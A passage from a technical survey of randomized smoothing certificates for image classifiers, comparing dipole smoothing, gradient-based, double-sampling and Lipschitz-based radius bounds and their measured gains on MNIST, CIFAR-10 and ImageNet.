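Another sign is that errors occur on opposite sides of x. Levine and colleagues classify both x + ε and x − ε for every noise vector ε they draw, a method they call Gaussian dipole smoothing. If the base classifier is wrong at both points, a perturbation that moves toward one error moves away from the other. This check uses only the two labels, not the components of the noise vector, so the estimate does not involve the dimension d.

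### The two measured quantities

Dipole smoothing replaces the single probability p with two probabilities:

- S is the probability that x + ε and x − ε both get the top class.
- A is the probability that x + ε gets the top class and x − ε does not.

(Levine and colleagues write Cˢ and Cᴺ.) Together they give p = S + A. Since −ε has the same distribution as ε, the probability that only x − ε gets the top class is also A. The remaining probability, 1 − S − 2A, is the chance of a double error, where neither copy gets the top class.

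Theorem 3 of Levine and colleagues states that for every base classifier and every perturbation δ of length r,

p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − r/σ) + Φ(w − r/σ) − Φ(−w − r/σ), with w = Φ⁻¹((1 + S)/2).

The right-hand side falls steadily as r grows. The certified radius is the r at which it reaches one half, and one numerical search finds this value.

### Splitting the classifier in two

The proof splits f(x + ε) into two parts. The symmetric part, f(x + ε)f(x − ε), is 1 where both x + ε and x − ε get the top class. The non-symmetric part is the remainder, which is 1 where only x + ε does. Their averages over the noise are S and A, respectively.

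Both parts of this split stay between 0 and 1, whereas the odd part in the usual even-odd split of a function takes negative values. Each part can therefore serve as a classifier of its own, and the worst-case argument for the value-only certificate applies to each.

Let t again be the displacement from x along δ in units of σ, and let L(t) be the ratio of the two noise densities. The vote at x + δ is the sum of the contributions from the two parts, and the proof minimizes each contribution separately.

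The only constraint on the non-symmetric part is its average A. Its vote at x + δ is therefore lowest when it is the half-space t < Φ⁻¹(A), which extends in the direction opposite δ, and that lowest vote is Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − r/σ).

The symmetric part cannot be pushed behind x in this way, because any region it occupies at t must also appear at −t. Placing it at both points costs

L(t) + L(−t) = 2 exp(−r²/(2σ²)) cosh(rt/σ),

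which grows with the distance from x in either direction. The cheapest points are now those nearest to t = 0. Filling them outward until they hold probability S gives the slab −w < t < w, whose vote at x + δ is Φ(w − r/σ) − Φ(−w − r/σ). Adding the two minima gives the theorem. (The printed proof omits the factor r/σ inside the cosh, which does no harm because the function still grows with |t|.)

Levine and colleagues note that the two regions found by minimizing each part separately do not overlap, so a single classifier can reach the bound. Because S + 2A cannot exceed 1, the half-space ends at or before the point where the slab begins. From far behind x to far ahead of it, this worst-case classifier f is 1, then 0 in a layer behind x, then 1 in the slab around x, and finally 0. It has the measured S and A, and its vote equals the bound at every r, so no larger l2 radius follows from these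 two numbers.

### The radii for p = 0.8

With p = 0.8 and σ = 1, the errors have total probability 0.2. The radius depends on how much of this belongs to double errors:

| Share of errors in opposite pairs | S | A | w | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Half | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.036 | 1.013 |
| All | 0.8 | 0 | 1.282 | 1.268 |

When there are no double errors, Φ⁻¹(A) equals −w. Two terms of the bound then cancel, leaving the value-only bound, Φ(w − r). The layer of errors behind x also disappears.

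When half of the errors are in opposite pairs, the bound at r = 1.013 is

Φ(−2.295) + Φ(0.023) − Φ(−2.049) = 0.0109 + 0.5093 − 0.0202 = 0.500.

The worst-case classifier makes errors both ahead of x and behind it. The errors ahead lie beyond 1.04 and have probability 0.15. Those behind lie in a layer between 1.04 and 1.28, with probability 0.05, which mirrors the nearest third (by probability) of the errors ahead.

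When all the errors come in opposite pairs, A is zero and the worst case is the same symmetric slab as for a zero gradient, so the radius is the same.

In general, the errors ahead of x have probability (1 − S)/2, and the radius is at most σw. Since S cannot exceed p, the radius is also below σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2), which is also the upper bound on the gradient certificate. For both the disc classifier and the ball in 150,528 dimensions, the opposite of every error is also an error, and dipole smoothing certifies 1.27σ, the same radius as the gradient certificate.

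If errors at x + ε and x − ε are independent, the share of errors that occur in opposite pairs is 1 − p. The radius then rises from 0.25σ to 0.31σ at p = 0.6 and from 0.84σ to 0.90σ at p = 0.8, but by less than 0.1% at p = 0.99. A useful gain at high p therefore requires errors to occur in opposite pairs much more often than they would by chance.

### How the two certificates differ

If the classifier always gives both copies the same result, so that A = 0, the gradient of p is zero, because the contributions of ε and −ε cancel. More generally, the symmetric part of f never contributes to the gradient. Applying the earlier cap on the gradient to the non-symmetric part alone gives

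σ‖∇p‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(A)).

So the pair counts also bound the gradient norm, in any dimension. At p = 0.8 with half of the errors in opposite pairs, the bound is 0.176, compared with 0.280 from p alone. With this bound, the gradient certificate gives a radius of 0.96σ. The dipole certificate gives 1.01σ from the same counts, because S and A also restrict where the errors lie.

The reverse implication fails. Consider a classifier in the plane whose errors fill three wedges that start at x, each 24 degrees wide and 120 degrees apart. They hold 20% of the noise, so p = 0.8, and the gradient is zero because the three directions balance. But the points opposite each wedge all get the top class, so there are no double errors. The gradient certificate gives 1.27σ and the dipole certificate only 0.84σ. (The true radius is about 3.2σ, so both miss most of it.)

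With exact measurements at p = 0.8, the gradient certificate can exceed the dipole certificate by as much as 0.43σ, as it does for the three wedges, while the dipole certificate can exceed the gradient certificate by only about 0.06σ. The argument for dipole smoothing is therefore mainly statistical. Neither measurement makes the other redundant, and a certificate that used both could be larger than either, but Levine and colleagues do not derive one.

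Dipole smoothing also certifies only a ball, because S and A contain no information about direction. It therefore does not give the larger l1 and colour-channel radii that Mohapatra and colleagues obtain.

### The statistical cost

N model calls give only n = N/2 independent samples, because the two copies in each pair depend on each other. To bound S, the procedure counts the pairs in which both copies get the top class and computes a lower confidence bound. To bound A, it counts the pairs in which exactly one copy gets the top class and halves the resulting lower bound, which uses both members of each pair. Lower bounds are safe for both quantities because the guaranteed vote rises with S and with A. As with the gradient certificate, each bound gets a failure probability of α/2.

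The smaller sample size n widens the confidence interval more than the smaller failure probability α does. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the width of a binomial confidence interval as proportional to √(ln(1/α)/n) when the probability is not close to 0 or 1. Halving n therefore widens the interval by 41%, while reducing α from 0.001 to 0.0005 widens it by 5%.

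Even so, the loss in radius is small. With N = 100,000, α = 0.001 and counts close to their expected values, the radii at p = 0.8 are as follows, in units of σ:

| Share of errors in opposite pairs | Exact S and A | 50,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Half | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| All | 1.27 | 1.25 |

The value-only certificate gives 0.83σ from 100,000 ordinary votes. Dipole smoothing therefore loses about 0.01σ when there are no double errors and keeps nearly all of its gain when there are many. These figures are the same for a 49-pixel digit and an ImageNet photograph. The gradient certificate, using Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator with the same N and a true gradient of zero, gives about 1.13σ on CIFAR-10 and 1.00σ on ImageNet.

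An input near the decision boundary is more likely to lose its certificate than under the value-only procedure. At a tiny radius, the guaranteed vote is the sum of the lower bounds on S and A, and each bound has its own margin of error. If errors at opposite points are independent, the top class needs about 51.0% of 100,000 votes, compared with 50.5% under the value-only procedure.

When the vote is unanimous, having half as many independent samples does not itself reduce the radius. The lower bound on S is then (α/2)^(1/n), which allows about twice as many undetected errors as a bound from N independent votes. But the worst-case slab puts only half of those errors ahead of x, so the two factors cancel. Only the split of α reduces the radius, by as little as it does for the gradient certificate, for which Levine and colleagues report 0.947 instead of 0.953 at σ = 0.25. An unequal split again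 recovers most of the loss. Voráček's randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound could also replace both bounds. It is never looser on average, and it helps most when the probability is close to 1.

Statisticians also use opposite samples to reduce the variance of an average, a long-established method called antithetic sampling. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), it works well when the odd part of a function varies more than the even part, and at worst it doubles the variance. For the half-space classifier at p = 0.8, pairing lowers the variance of the estimated vote share by 25%. For a fully symmetric classifier, it doubles the variance because both samples in a pair always give the same result. Dipole smoothing increases the radius most for these symmetric classifiers, for which pairing is the least efficient way to estimate p.

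Unlike the gradient certificate, a dipole certificate requires running the network again after an ordinary run of randomized smoothing, because the stored votes do not come from opposite pairs of noise vectors.

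## Experiments on small data, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On real images, both the gradient certificate and dipole smoothing increased l2 radii only slightly. The gradient certificate helped more when the attacker was bounded in l1 or could change only the red channel. Levine and colleagues tested the gradient certificate on small inputs and dipole smoothing on digits and photographs. Mohapatra and colleagues, who had the better estimator, applied the gradient certificate directly to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both papers present their results in plots without tables and describe most gains only in words such as "marginal", "modest" and "significant". The formulas in the two papers show how large these gains could have been.

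### The gradient certificate on small inputs

The simplest test uses the Swiss Roll, a dataset of points in the plane whose two classes curl around each other. Levine and colleagues drew N = 10⁸ noisy copies of each point. In two dimensions, this leaves an error of about 0.002 in m², the square of the scaled gradient norm, so the test comes close to using exact gradients.

Even so, the gains were marginal. In many places along the decision boundary, the value-only balls around points of opposite classes nearly touched, which left almost no room for larger radii. Radii grew noticeably only for the class that the other class surrounds on several sides, especially near its centre, where p peaks, the gradient is small and the theory predicts a gain. But a long, smooth boundary in the plane looks locally like the edge of a half-space, for which the value-only radius is already exact, and decision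 boundaries in thousands of dimensions may not look like this.

The main small-data test used MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels (d = 49), with σ = 0.25 and 1,000 test images. For each image, Levine and colleagues computed the percentage change in radius relative to the value-only certificate with the same N, and plotted the distribution. They saw no significant increases until N reached 10⁷. They also ran the test at N = 10⁸, which takes 100 billion classifications for each method and is practical only with a very small network.

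In another test, they reduced each digit to its ten principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The gradient certificate then gave a marginal benefit at N = 10⁶. If the components are not rescaled, a radius certified this way also holds for the 49-pixel image, because projecting a perturbation onto these directions can't make it longer.

These thresholds closely follow the error bound of the paired estimator. The table gives the error in m² and the highest p at which even an estimate of exactly zero could increase the radius.

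| Data | N | Error in m² | Highest p with a possible gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 digits | 10⁵ | 0.35 | none | not significant |
| 7 × 7 digits | 10⁶ | 0.11 | 0.73 | not significant |
| 7 × 7 digits | 10⁷ | 0.034 | 0.89 | significant |
| 7 × 7 digits | 10⁸ | 0.011 | 0.95 | significant |
| Ten components | 10⁶ | 0.049 | 0.86 | marginal |
| Swiss Roll | 10⁸ | 0.002 | 0.98 | marginal |

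At N = 10⁶, only digits with p below 0.73 could gain, and most correctly classified digits are probably above that. With the two-average estimator and the tail bound suited to small inputs, N = 10⁵ would allow gains for p up to about 0.987, though neither paper tested this. The need for 10⁷ samples therefore comes from the estimator rather than the gradient certificate.

Changing the noise level had the effect the theory predicts. At σ = 0.12 the gains on the digits shrank, because less noise gives more images a high p. At σ = 0.5 the new certificates had larger effects, but the smoothed classifier also made more mistakes.

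### Dipole smoothing on digits and photographs

Dipole smoothing, which classifies x + ε and x − ε together, needed fewer samples than the gradient certificate. On the 7 by 7 digits, it increased the radii of many images at sample counts where the gradient certificate had no significant effect. Dipole smoothing did worse than the value-only certificate at σ = 0.5 and N = 10⁵, which Levine and colleagues attribute to estimation error near p = 0.5.

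They then ran dipole smoothing on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) and on ImageNet at the highest three. Each setting used 500 test images at N = 10⁵ and 100 at N = 10⁶. On CIFAR-10, the method appeared beneficial at N = 10⁵ for every noise level except 0.12. At σ = 0.25, the improvements on both datasets were modest and clearest at N = 10⁶.

Most of the gains were for images with small certified radii. Images with large radii could lose, but typically by less than 1%. Among these, the losses were largest for images with a unanimous vote.

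With N = 10⁵ and typical counts, independent errors alone produce a gain of about 15% at p = 0.6 and 7% at p = 0.8, so a modest gain does not show that a network's errors tend to lie on opposite sides of an image. Comparing the share of double errors with (1 − p)² for each image would show whether real networks make them more often than chance predicts. Levine and colleagues counted the double errors to compute the certificate but report only the resulting radii.

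### An apparent loss from rounding

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and N = 10⁵, dipole smoothing appeared to do worse than the value-only certificate, although it did better at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1. Levine and colleagues traced the result at σ = 0.5 to rounding. Their code, adapted from that of Cohen and colleagues, records each radius to three significant figures.

For an image with a unanimous vote, the value-only radius is 3.812σ and the dipole radius is 3.788σ. The loss is 0.6% at every noise level, but rounding changes it:

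| σ | Value-only, as recorded | Dipole, as recorded | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 0.5% |

At σ = 0.5 the apparent loss is 1.05%. Many ImageNet images have unanimous votes, so rounding moved a large group of them together into the part of the plot for losses above 1%. This explanation is convincing because the recorded values follow directly from the formulas. The measured effects are so small that an error in the third significant figure could reverse the apparent result for a whole setting.

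### How precise these comparisons are

Levine and colleagues gave both methods the same number of network evaluations, so dipole smoothing did not benefit from extra ones. Other factors make the comparisons less precise than they could be.

The authors drew separate noise samples for each method because dipole smoothing has to draw its samples in opposite pairs, and they acknowledge that this adds some random variation to the results at N = 10⁵. Two independent value-only runs on the same image at that N typically give radii that differ by about 2% at p = 0.6 and 15% at p = 0.52. The images with the smallest radii therefore have both the largest real gains and the largest random changes. The random changes should roughly cancel over many images, but the gain for any single image means little. The gradient certificate didn't need separate samples, because it can reuse the value-only votes.

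Measuring gains as percentages also gives a lot of weight to these images. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a 100% gain, though it hardly changes what an attacker can do.

The test sets are also small. If 20 of 100 images gain more than a given amount, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole dataset runs from 13% to 29%. This also weakens the comparison between sample counts, because going from N = 10⁵ to N = 10⁶ reduces the test set from 500 images to 100. The test sets are small because sampling is slow. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, a million samples take 18 minutes per ImageNet image, or about 31 hours for 100 images at one noise level.

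The comparison leaves out images that neither method classified correctly and certified. This is reasonable for measuring a change in radius, but a gain for half of the plotted images covers less than half of the test set.

### The gradient certificate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Mohapatra and colleagues computed both certificates for the models that Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian noise, so any difference in the results comes from the certificates. Both certificates had a total failure probability of 0.001 and used the same number of samples per image, 200,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 for ImageNet. The paper doesn't give the number of test images.

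On both datasets, the gain in l2 certified accuracy was marginal. The gains were significant in l1 and when the attacker could change only the red channel, but the l1 results still fell short of those from uniform noise.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Mohapatra and colleagues where the l1 results for the value-only certificate came from, since Cohen and colleagues don't mention an l1 radius. They come from the l2 radius R, which is also a valid l1 radius because a perturbation is never longer in l2 than in l1. The value-only radius for the red channel is also R, so all three tests have the same baseline and their gains can be compared directly.

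The results rank in the order expected from the shape of the certified region. At p = 0.8 and half the largest gradient, exact measurements would increase the l2 radius by 20%, the l1 radius by about 60%, and the red-channel radius by an amount in between.

The same reviewer judged the l1 improvement "somewhat limited" and wrote that attacks on a subspace are not common in practice. The objection about subspaces seems fair for the red channel, since an attacker who can alter one colour of a digital image can usually alter all three. The red channel is still a useful test of the theory, because it changes the attacker's options without changing the norm.

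### The l∞ test

The l∞ results are harder to interpret. Mohapatra and colleagues ran this test only on CIFAR-10, with 4,000,000 samples per image, because their estimate of the gradient's l1 norm was too noisy at 200,000. They list l∞ among the significant improvements but later in the same section call the improvements "small in magnitude". They consider the result notable because Gaussian noise already gives the best l∞ radius that a value-only certificate can achieve, so any gain exceeds that limit.

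The gain is small in pixel values. The paper divides the l2 radius by √d to get the l∞ radius, so the largest possible l2 gain of 0.46σ becomes an l∞ gain of 0.0083σ for CIFAR-10. This is about half of one brightness level out of 255 at σ = 0.25, and about two levels at σ = 1.

The larger sample also complicates the comparison. If the two radii differ only by a factor of √d, their relative gains must be equal at equal sample counts. With 4,000,000 samples, the gradient certificate can increase the l2 radius for p up to about 0.997, compared with 0.98 at 200,000, so an l2 test with this many samples would also have improved on the published results. The paper states equal budgets for the main tests but doesn't say whether the l∞ baseline also had 4,000,000 samples. This matters most for unanimous votes, where going from 200,000 to 4,000,000 samples alone increases the value-only radius by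 about 17%.

### ImageNet results by noise level and sample count

The appendix of Mohapatra and colleagues plots the three ImageNet models separately, and most of the improvement for each is at small radii. This is consistent with the limit of about 2.1σ, beyond which estimation error rules out any l2 gain. A unanimous vote certifies 4.4σ with 1,250,000 samples, so no l2 gain is possible over about half of the range.

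The limit is higher in l1, at about 2.8σ for an image with no dominant coordinate, because the largest partial derivative is easier to estimate. This may be another reason the l1 improvements were easier to see.

The paper also plots l1 certified accuracy for six sample counts, from 200,000 to 6,400,000. Only the test with 1,250,000 samples was run, and the other five curves use its estimates with confidence intervals recomputed for each sample count. More samples extended the gains to larger radii, but even 6,400,000 gave no improvement at the largest radii. The formulas predict that 32 times as many samples would extend the gains only from about 2.6σ to 3.0σ.

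This is a projection, not an experiment. A real run with 200,000 samples would have noisier gradient estimates as well as wider intervals, so the curve for that count is probably slightly too favourable. For an image with a unanimous vote, the projection to 6,400,000 samples assumes that the extra five million votes would also be unanimous. This assumption helps both certificates, so it affects the absolute radii more than the difference between them. Neither problem changes the main finding that more samples help slowly. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues, 6,400,000 samples would take about two hours per image.

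### Why the l2 gains are small

Mohapatra and colleagues say the l2 gains are marginal because existing methods already produce near-optimal radii. The Swiss Roll test supports this for points in the plane, where the certified balls nearly touch. The evidence is weaker for photographs. The attacks of Cohen and colleagues found a label change within 1.5 times the certified radius for only 17% of ImageNet images, so it is unclear how close most of the radii are to the true ones.

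High values of p explain much of the result. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires p of at least 0.977. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, 49% of all images reached that radius, nearly three quarters of the 67% that were classified correctly. At p = 0.977, an exact gradient of zero would increase the radius by 14%. With the gradient norm estimated from 1,250,000 samples, the increase falls to about 3%, and it soon disappears as p rises. Levine and colleagues give the same reason for their weaker results at low noise.

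For the remaining images, the gain depends on the size of the gradient. Neither paper publishes the gradient norms it measured. Plotting them against p would show how much improvement was possible, which can only be estimated indirectly from the results. If most gradients were close to zero, the certified region would be close to a ball, and the gains in l2, l1 and the red channel would be about equal. The l2 gains were much smaller, so many images with moderate p probably have gradients well above zero. But part of the difference must come from estimation error, since l1 gains remain possible at values of p where the l2 estimate is already too imprecise.

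Certified accuracy also changes little when radii grow by small amounts. In the ImageNet results at σ = 0.25, it falls by 18 percentage points between radius 0 and radius 0.5, an average of 3.6 points for every 0.1. The largest possible gain in radius at this noise level is 0.115. Even if every image received this gain, certified accuracy at a given radius in this range would rise by only about 4 points on average. At half the largest gradient and p = 0.8, the radius grows by 0.04, which would raise certified accuracy by about 1.5 points. Certified accuracy at radius 0 cannot improve, because both certificates require p to be above one half.

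A classifier trained to have small gradients, or to make its errors on opposite sides of each image, might gain more. Mohapatra and colleagues did not test this, since they used only existing models trained for ordinary accuracy under noise. But at this noise level, training that changes the gradient without changing p cannot exceed the 4-point limit.

### Curves that combine several classifiers

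For CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues plot the best certified accuracy at each radius over the four noise levels. They do this for both certificates, so the comparison has no obvious bias. But neither curve describes a single classifier, because models with little noise do best at small radii and models with more noise do best at large radii. Anyone deploying a smoothed classifier has to choose σ in advance.

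Taking the best σ can also hide gains. Suppose the model with σ = 0.25 is best at some radius under the value-only certificate, and the model with σ = 0.5 is 4 points behind. If the gradient certificate raises the accuracy of the σ = 0.5 model by 3 points, the plotted curve does not move. The separate ImageNet plots avoid this problem and show the same marginal l2 gains, so the choice of curve is not the main reason for the small effect.

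The claim that the gradient certificate gives the "best joint performance" across several kinds of attack is about one classifier facing all of them. But in the CIFAR-10 plots, the best l1 result may come from a model with σ = 1 and the best l2 result from one with σ = 0.12. Even for a single model, separate curves don't show the share of images certified against both attacks at once. For Gaussian smoothing, this share is probably close to the smaller of the two individual shares, because a high p increases both radii, but Mohapatra and colleagues do not report it.

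Another reviewer of the paper by Mohapatra and colleagues wanted a test of whether images with larger certified regions are harder to attack. Neither 2020 paper includes one. It would have helped determine whether a small gain means that the true radius is only slightly larger than the value-only radius, or that it is much larger but gradient information is not enough to prove it.

### Whether the misprints affected the results

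The results also suggest that the misprints in the formulas of Mohapatra and colleagues did not reach their code. With the sign error, the printed l2 equation doubles the value-only radius at p = 0.8 and half the largest gradient, and gives still more for larger gradients. The reported gains were marginal, so the code almost certainly used the correct sign. Leaving out the division by √d would have multiplied the l∞ radii by about 55 on CIFAR-10, which is incompatible with an improvement that is "small in magnitude".

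The missing factor of σ² in the gradient estimate is harder to rule out. At σ = 0.25 it would make every gradient look 16 times smaller, so most images would receive nearly the full gain that a zero gradient would give. On ImageNet this would still add only about 4 points of l2 certified accuracy, which a reader might also call marginal. The mistake would have no effect at σ = 1, where the factor equals 1, so the results for that model are the safest to rely on.

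## Later methods that replace the sampled gradient

Estimating the gradient takes hundreds of thousands of votes per image and adds little to the l2 radius, so later researchers looked for other facts about the base classifier that would enlarge the radius with less computation. One approach measures the top-class probability under an extra kind of noise. Another limits how steeply the base classifier's scores can change, which also limits the gradient of p without sampling.

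### Voting under an extra noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) classifies noisy copies of the input drawn from two distributions. The first defines the smoothed classifier and gives p as before. The second is used only for certification and gives q, the probability of the top class under that noise. The certified radius is the largest one that holds for every base classifier with these values of p and q.

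The worst case again follows from the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma. It has f = 1 wherever the density of the main noise around x + δ is below

λ₁ × (main density around x) + λ₂ × (extra density around x),

with λ₁ and λ₂ chosen to match p and q. If the main noise is Gaussian and the extra noise is the same Gaussian cut off outside a ball, this classifier has two flat boundaries perpendicular to δ, one for points inside the ball and one for points outside.

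The disc classifier shows how much q can improve the certificate. If the extra noise is the Gaussian noise that falls within 1.79σ of x, the region where f = 1, then q = 1 and f must be 1 throughout the disc. The disc already accounts for all of p = 0.8, so f must be 0 everywhere else. The certified radius is then the true radius, 1.46σ, rather than the gradient certificate's 1.27σ. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with two classes, one additional number is enough to certify the true radius if the extra noise covers exactly the region of one class.

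The extra noise can also have the same shape as the main noise but a smaller σ. For Gaussian noise, comparing p at two nearby noise levels amounts to measuring the trace of the Hessian, since the rate of change of p with σ² is half that trace. But q is a share of votes, so the usual binomial bound applies and the error in estimating q does not grow with d.

### A radius of order √d

Li and colleagues prove that double sampling can certify an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough, which would stop the l∞ radius from shrinking as the dimension grows. The proof needs a different noise distribution and a strong assumption about the classifier.

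Gaussian noise vectors in high dimension all have nearly the same length. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 80% of them are within 0.25% of the typical length. A fairly short step therefore pushes most noisy copies out of a ball around x, and the true radius of the ball classifier grows only like the fourth root of d. Li and colleagues instead use a generalized Gaussian, with density proportional to

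‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)),

where k is slightly below d/2 and σ′ keeps the root-mean-square length the same as for Gaussian noise. In the version for ImageNet, the middle 80% of lengths range from 0.66 to 1.29 times the root-mean-square length. Many copies then stay inside the ball even after a step proportional to √d.

Under this assumption, which Li and colleagues call concentration, the base classifier makes no errors on some fixed share of the shortest noise vectors, such as the shorter half. They found that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy it for a significant portion of inputs. But no finite sample can confirm it, because even N unanimous votes only establish that q is at least α^(1/N). When they included this sampling error in a simulation with p = 0.6, the growth with √d quickly disappeared, although the radius remained larger than the value-only radius.

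The earlier argument about an undetected flat boundary explains why. With the ImageNet version of the generalized Gaussian, 100,000 votes cannot reliably certify a radius above about 7.5σ, however large d is. The limit for ordinary Gaussian noise is 5.2σ. For ImageNet, the theorem's radius of 0.02σ√d is about 7.8σ, slightly more than 100,000 votes can reliably certify.

### Measured gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

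Li and colleagues gave both certificates 100,000 samples per image and a total failure probability of 0.001. For double sampling, they split the samples equally between the two distributions. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 test images for networks trained with noise from the main distribution. At each radius, it gives the best result from three noise levels.

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
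|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, value-only | 41.3% | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, double sampling | 42.7% | 20.6% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, value-only | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% |
| ImageNet, double sampling | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% |

Two other training methods gave similar gains. At σ = 1, the average certified radius of the networks in the table rose by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet.

These gains are measured against the value-only certificate under the same generalized Gaussian noise, a weaker baseline than ordinary Gaussian noise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, double sampling raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 47.9%, but Cohen and colleagues had already reached 49% at that noise level and radius with ordinary Gaussian noise and p alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training gives accuracy similar to or slightly higher than their method's.

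They think training could be improved, since nobody had yet designed a training method for double sampling. When a network was trained on ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius compared with the value-only certificate. Training on the generalized noise made the network more robust, but it helped the value-only certificate more, so the difference shrank.

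### The case against gradient certificates

An appendix of the same paper compares double sampling with the gradient certificate. Li and colleagues say they did not run the gradient certificate because it supports only ordinary Gaussian noise, its published experiments used far more samples, and Mohapatra and colleagues had not released their code. Instead, they reproduced the published l2 curves and observed that its gains were small, especially on ImageNet, despite 1,250,000 samples per image, while double sampling produced a visible gain with 100,000.

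This is good evidence that double sampling gains more per sample over its own baseline, but it does not show that double sampling certifies more images, because the two baselines use different noise. The criticism also covers only l2 and l∞, while Mohapatra and colleagues found larger gains in l1 and for the red channel.

Li and colleagues also argue that an extra distribution is in principle more informative than derivatives at x. Determining the classifier completely requires derivatives of all infinitely many orders, but only one well-chosen distribution for two classes, or C − 1 for C classes. However, the ideal distribution has to match the region where f = 1, and someone who already knew that region for a neural network would have little need to measure q. Li and colleagues accept that such a distribution is hard to find, so this theoretical advantage has little practical importance.

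They state that gradient size was the only additional information earlier methods used for l2 and l∞, but they overlook dipole smoothing. It would have been a closer comparison because it also uses vote shares from 100,000 samples.

### Limiting the gradient through the architecture

If the base classifier's output can change only slowly, p cannot fall at the steepest rate that the value-only certificate allows. This argument requires continuous scores instead of labels. Let F be the network's score for the winning class, between 0 and 1, so that p is the average of F over the noise instead of a share of votes. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F, the most that F can change per unit of distance.

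Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the slope of p is then at most

L (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1)

everywhere. This is always below both L, the limit from the network alone, and 1/(σ√(2π)), the limit from smoothing alone. The improvement is largest when those two limits are equal, where the combined limit is 21% lower.

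For a 5-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 39%, from 27% with the network's Lipschitz constant alone and 28% with smoothing alone. The smoothing figure comes from a constant slope bound, which is half the one from Salman and colleagues but still cannot certify a radius above about 1.25σ, even when the vote is unanimous. The experiment therefore does not show a gain over the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

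Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, combine the Lipschitz constant with the stronger bound based on Φ⁻¹(p). The derivation has five steps:

1. Average F over every coordinate except the one along a chosen direction. This gives a function g(t) between 0 and 1, where t is the displacement in units of σ, and g can rise by at most Lσ per unit of t.
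2. Find the g with average p that makes the slope of p largest. Without a limit on g, the answer is a step from 0 to 1, which is the half-space. With the limit, it is a ramp that starts at some point u, rises at the rate Lσ and reaches 1 at u + 1/(Lσ).
3. Find u from p = 1 − Lσ ∫ Φ(s) ds, with the integral running from u to u + 1/(Lσ).
4. Compute the new cap on the scaled gradient norm, Lσ [Φ(u + 1/(Lσ)) − Φ(u)].
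5. Divide this cap by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the cap that applies without L. Take the largest ratio over all points within a distance ρ of x. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) divided by that ratio.

Delattre and colleagues illustrate the result with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, so Lσ = 0.48 and the ramp is 2.08σ wide. For p = 0.8, the third step gives u = −2.03. The cap on the scaled gradient norm is 0.48 × (Φ(0.05) − Φ(−2.03)) = 0.24, compared with 0.28 without L, a ratio of 0.86. The radius rises from 0.84σ to 0.98σ, or from 0.101 to 0.118 in input units. This 17% gain requires no gradient samples and is close to the 20% gain from an exact gradient of half the maximum size.

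The search over nearby points is unnecessary here if L holds everywhere. To reach a tie, p has to pass through the values between 0.8 and 0.5, and the ratio is highest at 0.8. Using the exact cap at each value of p gives a slightly larger radius, 0.99σ, the distance from x to the midpoint of the ramp.

### When the advantage disappears

The relative gain depends only on p and the product Lσ. As σ grows, the ramp becomes narrow compared with the noise and approaches a step. For L = 4 and p = 0.8, the gain, calculated using the distance to the midpoint, falls from 18% at σ = 0.12 to 4% at σ = 0.25 and 1% at σ = 0.5.

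Delattre and colleagues also report that the advantage shrinks as p approaches 1. At σ = 0.12, their formula with ρ = 0 gives a gain of 17% for p = 0.8, 12% for p = 0.99 and 8% for p = 0.9999. Part of this decline occurs because the formula applies the ratio at x to the whole distance. The distance to the midpoint exceeds the value-only radius by 18%, 16% and 13% for the same values of p.

A greater obstacle is that L is large in real networks. The usual guaranteed bound on L is the product of all the layers' constants. For ResNet-110, a standard image network, Delattre and colleagues found products between about 10 billion and 3 trillion, which make the ramp indistinguishable from a step. They also searched for the steepest slope near test inputs and found values between 4 and 27 for the versions trained with noise. Such a search can miss steeper places, so these values are not valid bounds.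 Even if they were, the gain at p = 0.8 would be less than 0.5% for each of these networks when smoothed with its training noise.

LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, comes closer to what the method needs. The version trained with noise at σ = 0.5 has a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 6. At p = 0.8, the gain is 8% with smoothing noise of 0.12, but it is again below 0.5% with smoothing noise of 0.5, the level used in training.

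The main experiment used this LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12 and 10,000 samples per image. The certified accuracy computed with the Lipschitz constant was closer to the accuracy measured under attack than the usual certified accuracy was. Delattre and colleagues set ρ = 0 and describe the result as an approximation that helps explain the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, not as a guarantee. They note that the attack should ideally have targeted the smoothed classifier directly, so the gap does not measure how loose the certificate is.

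### What the black box provided

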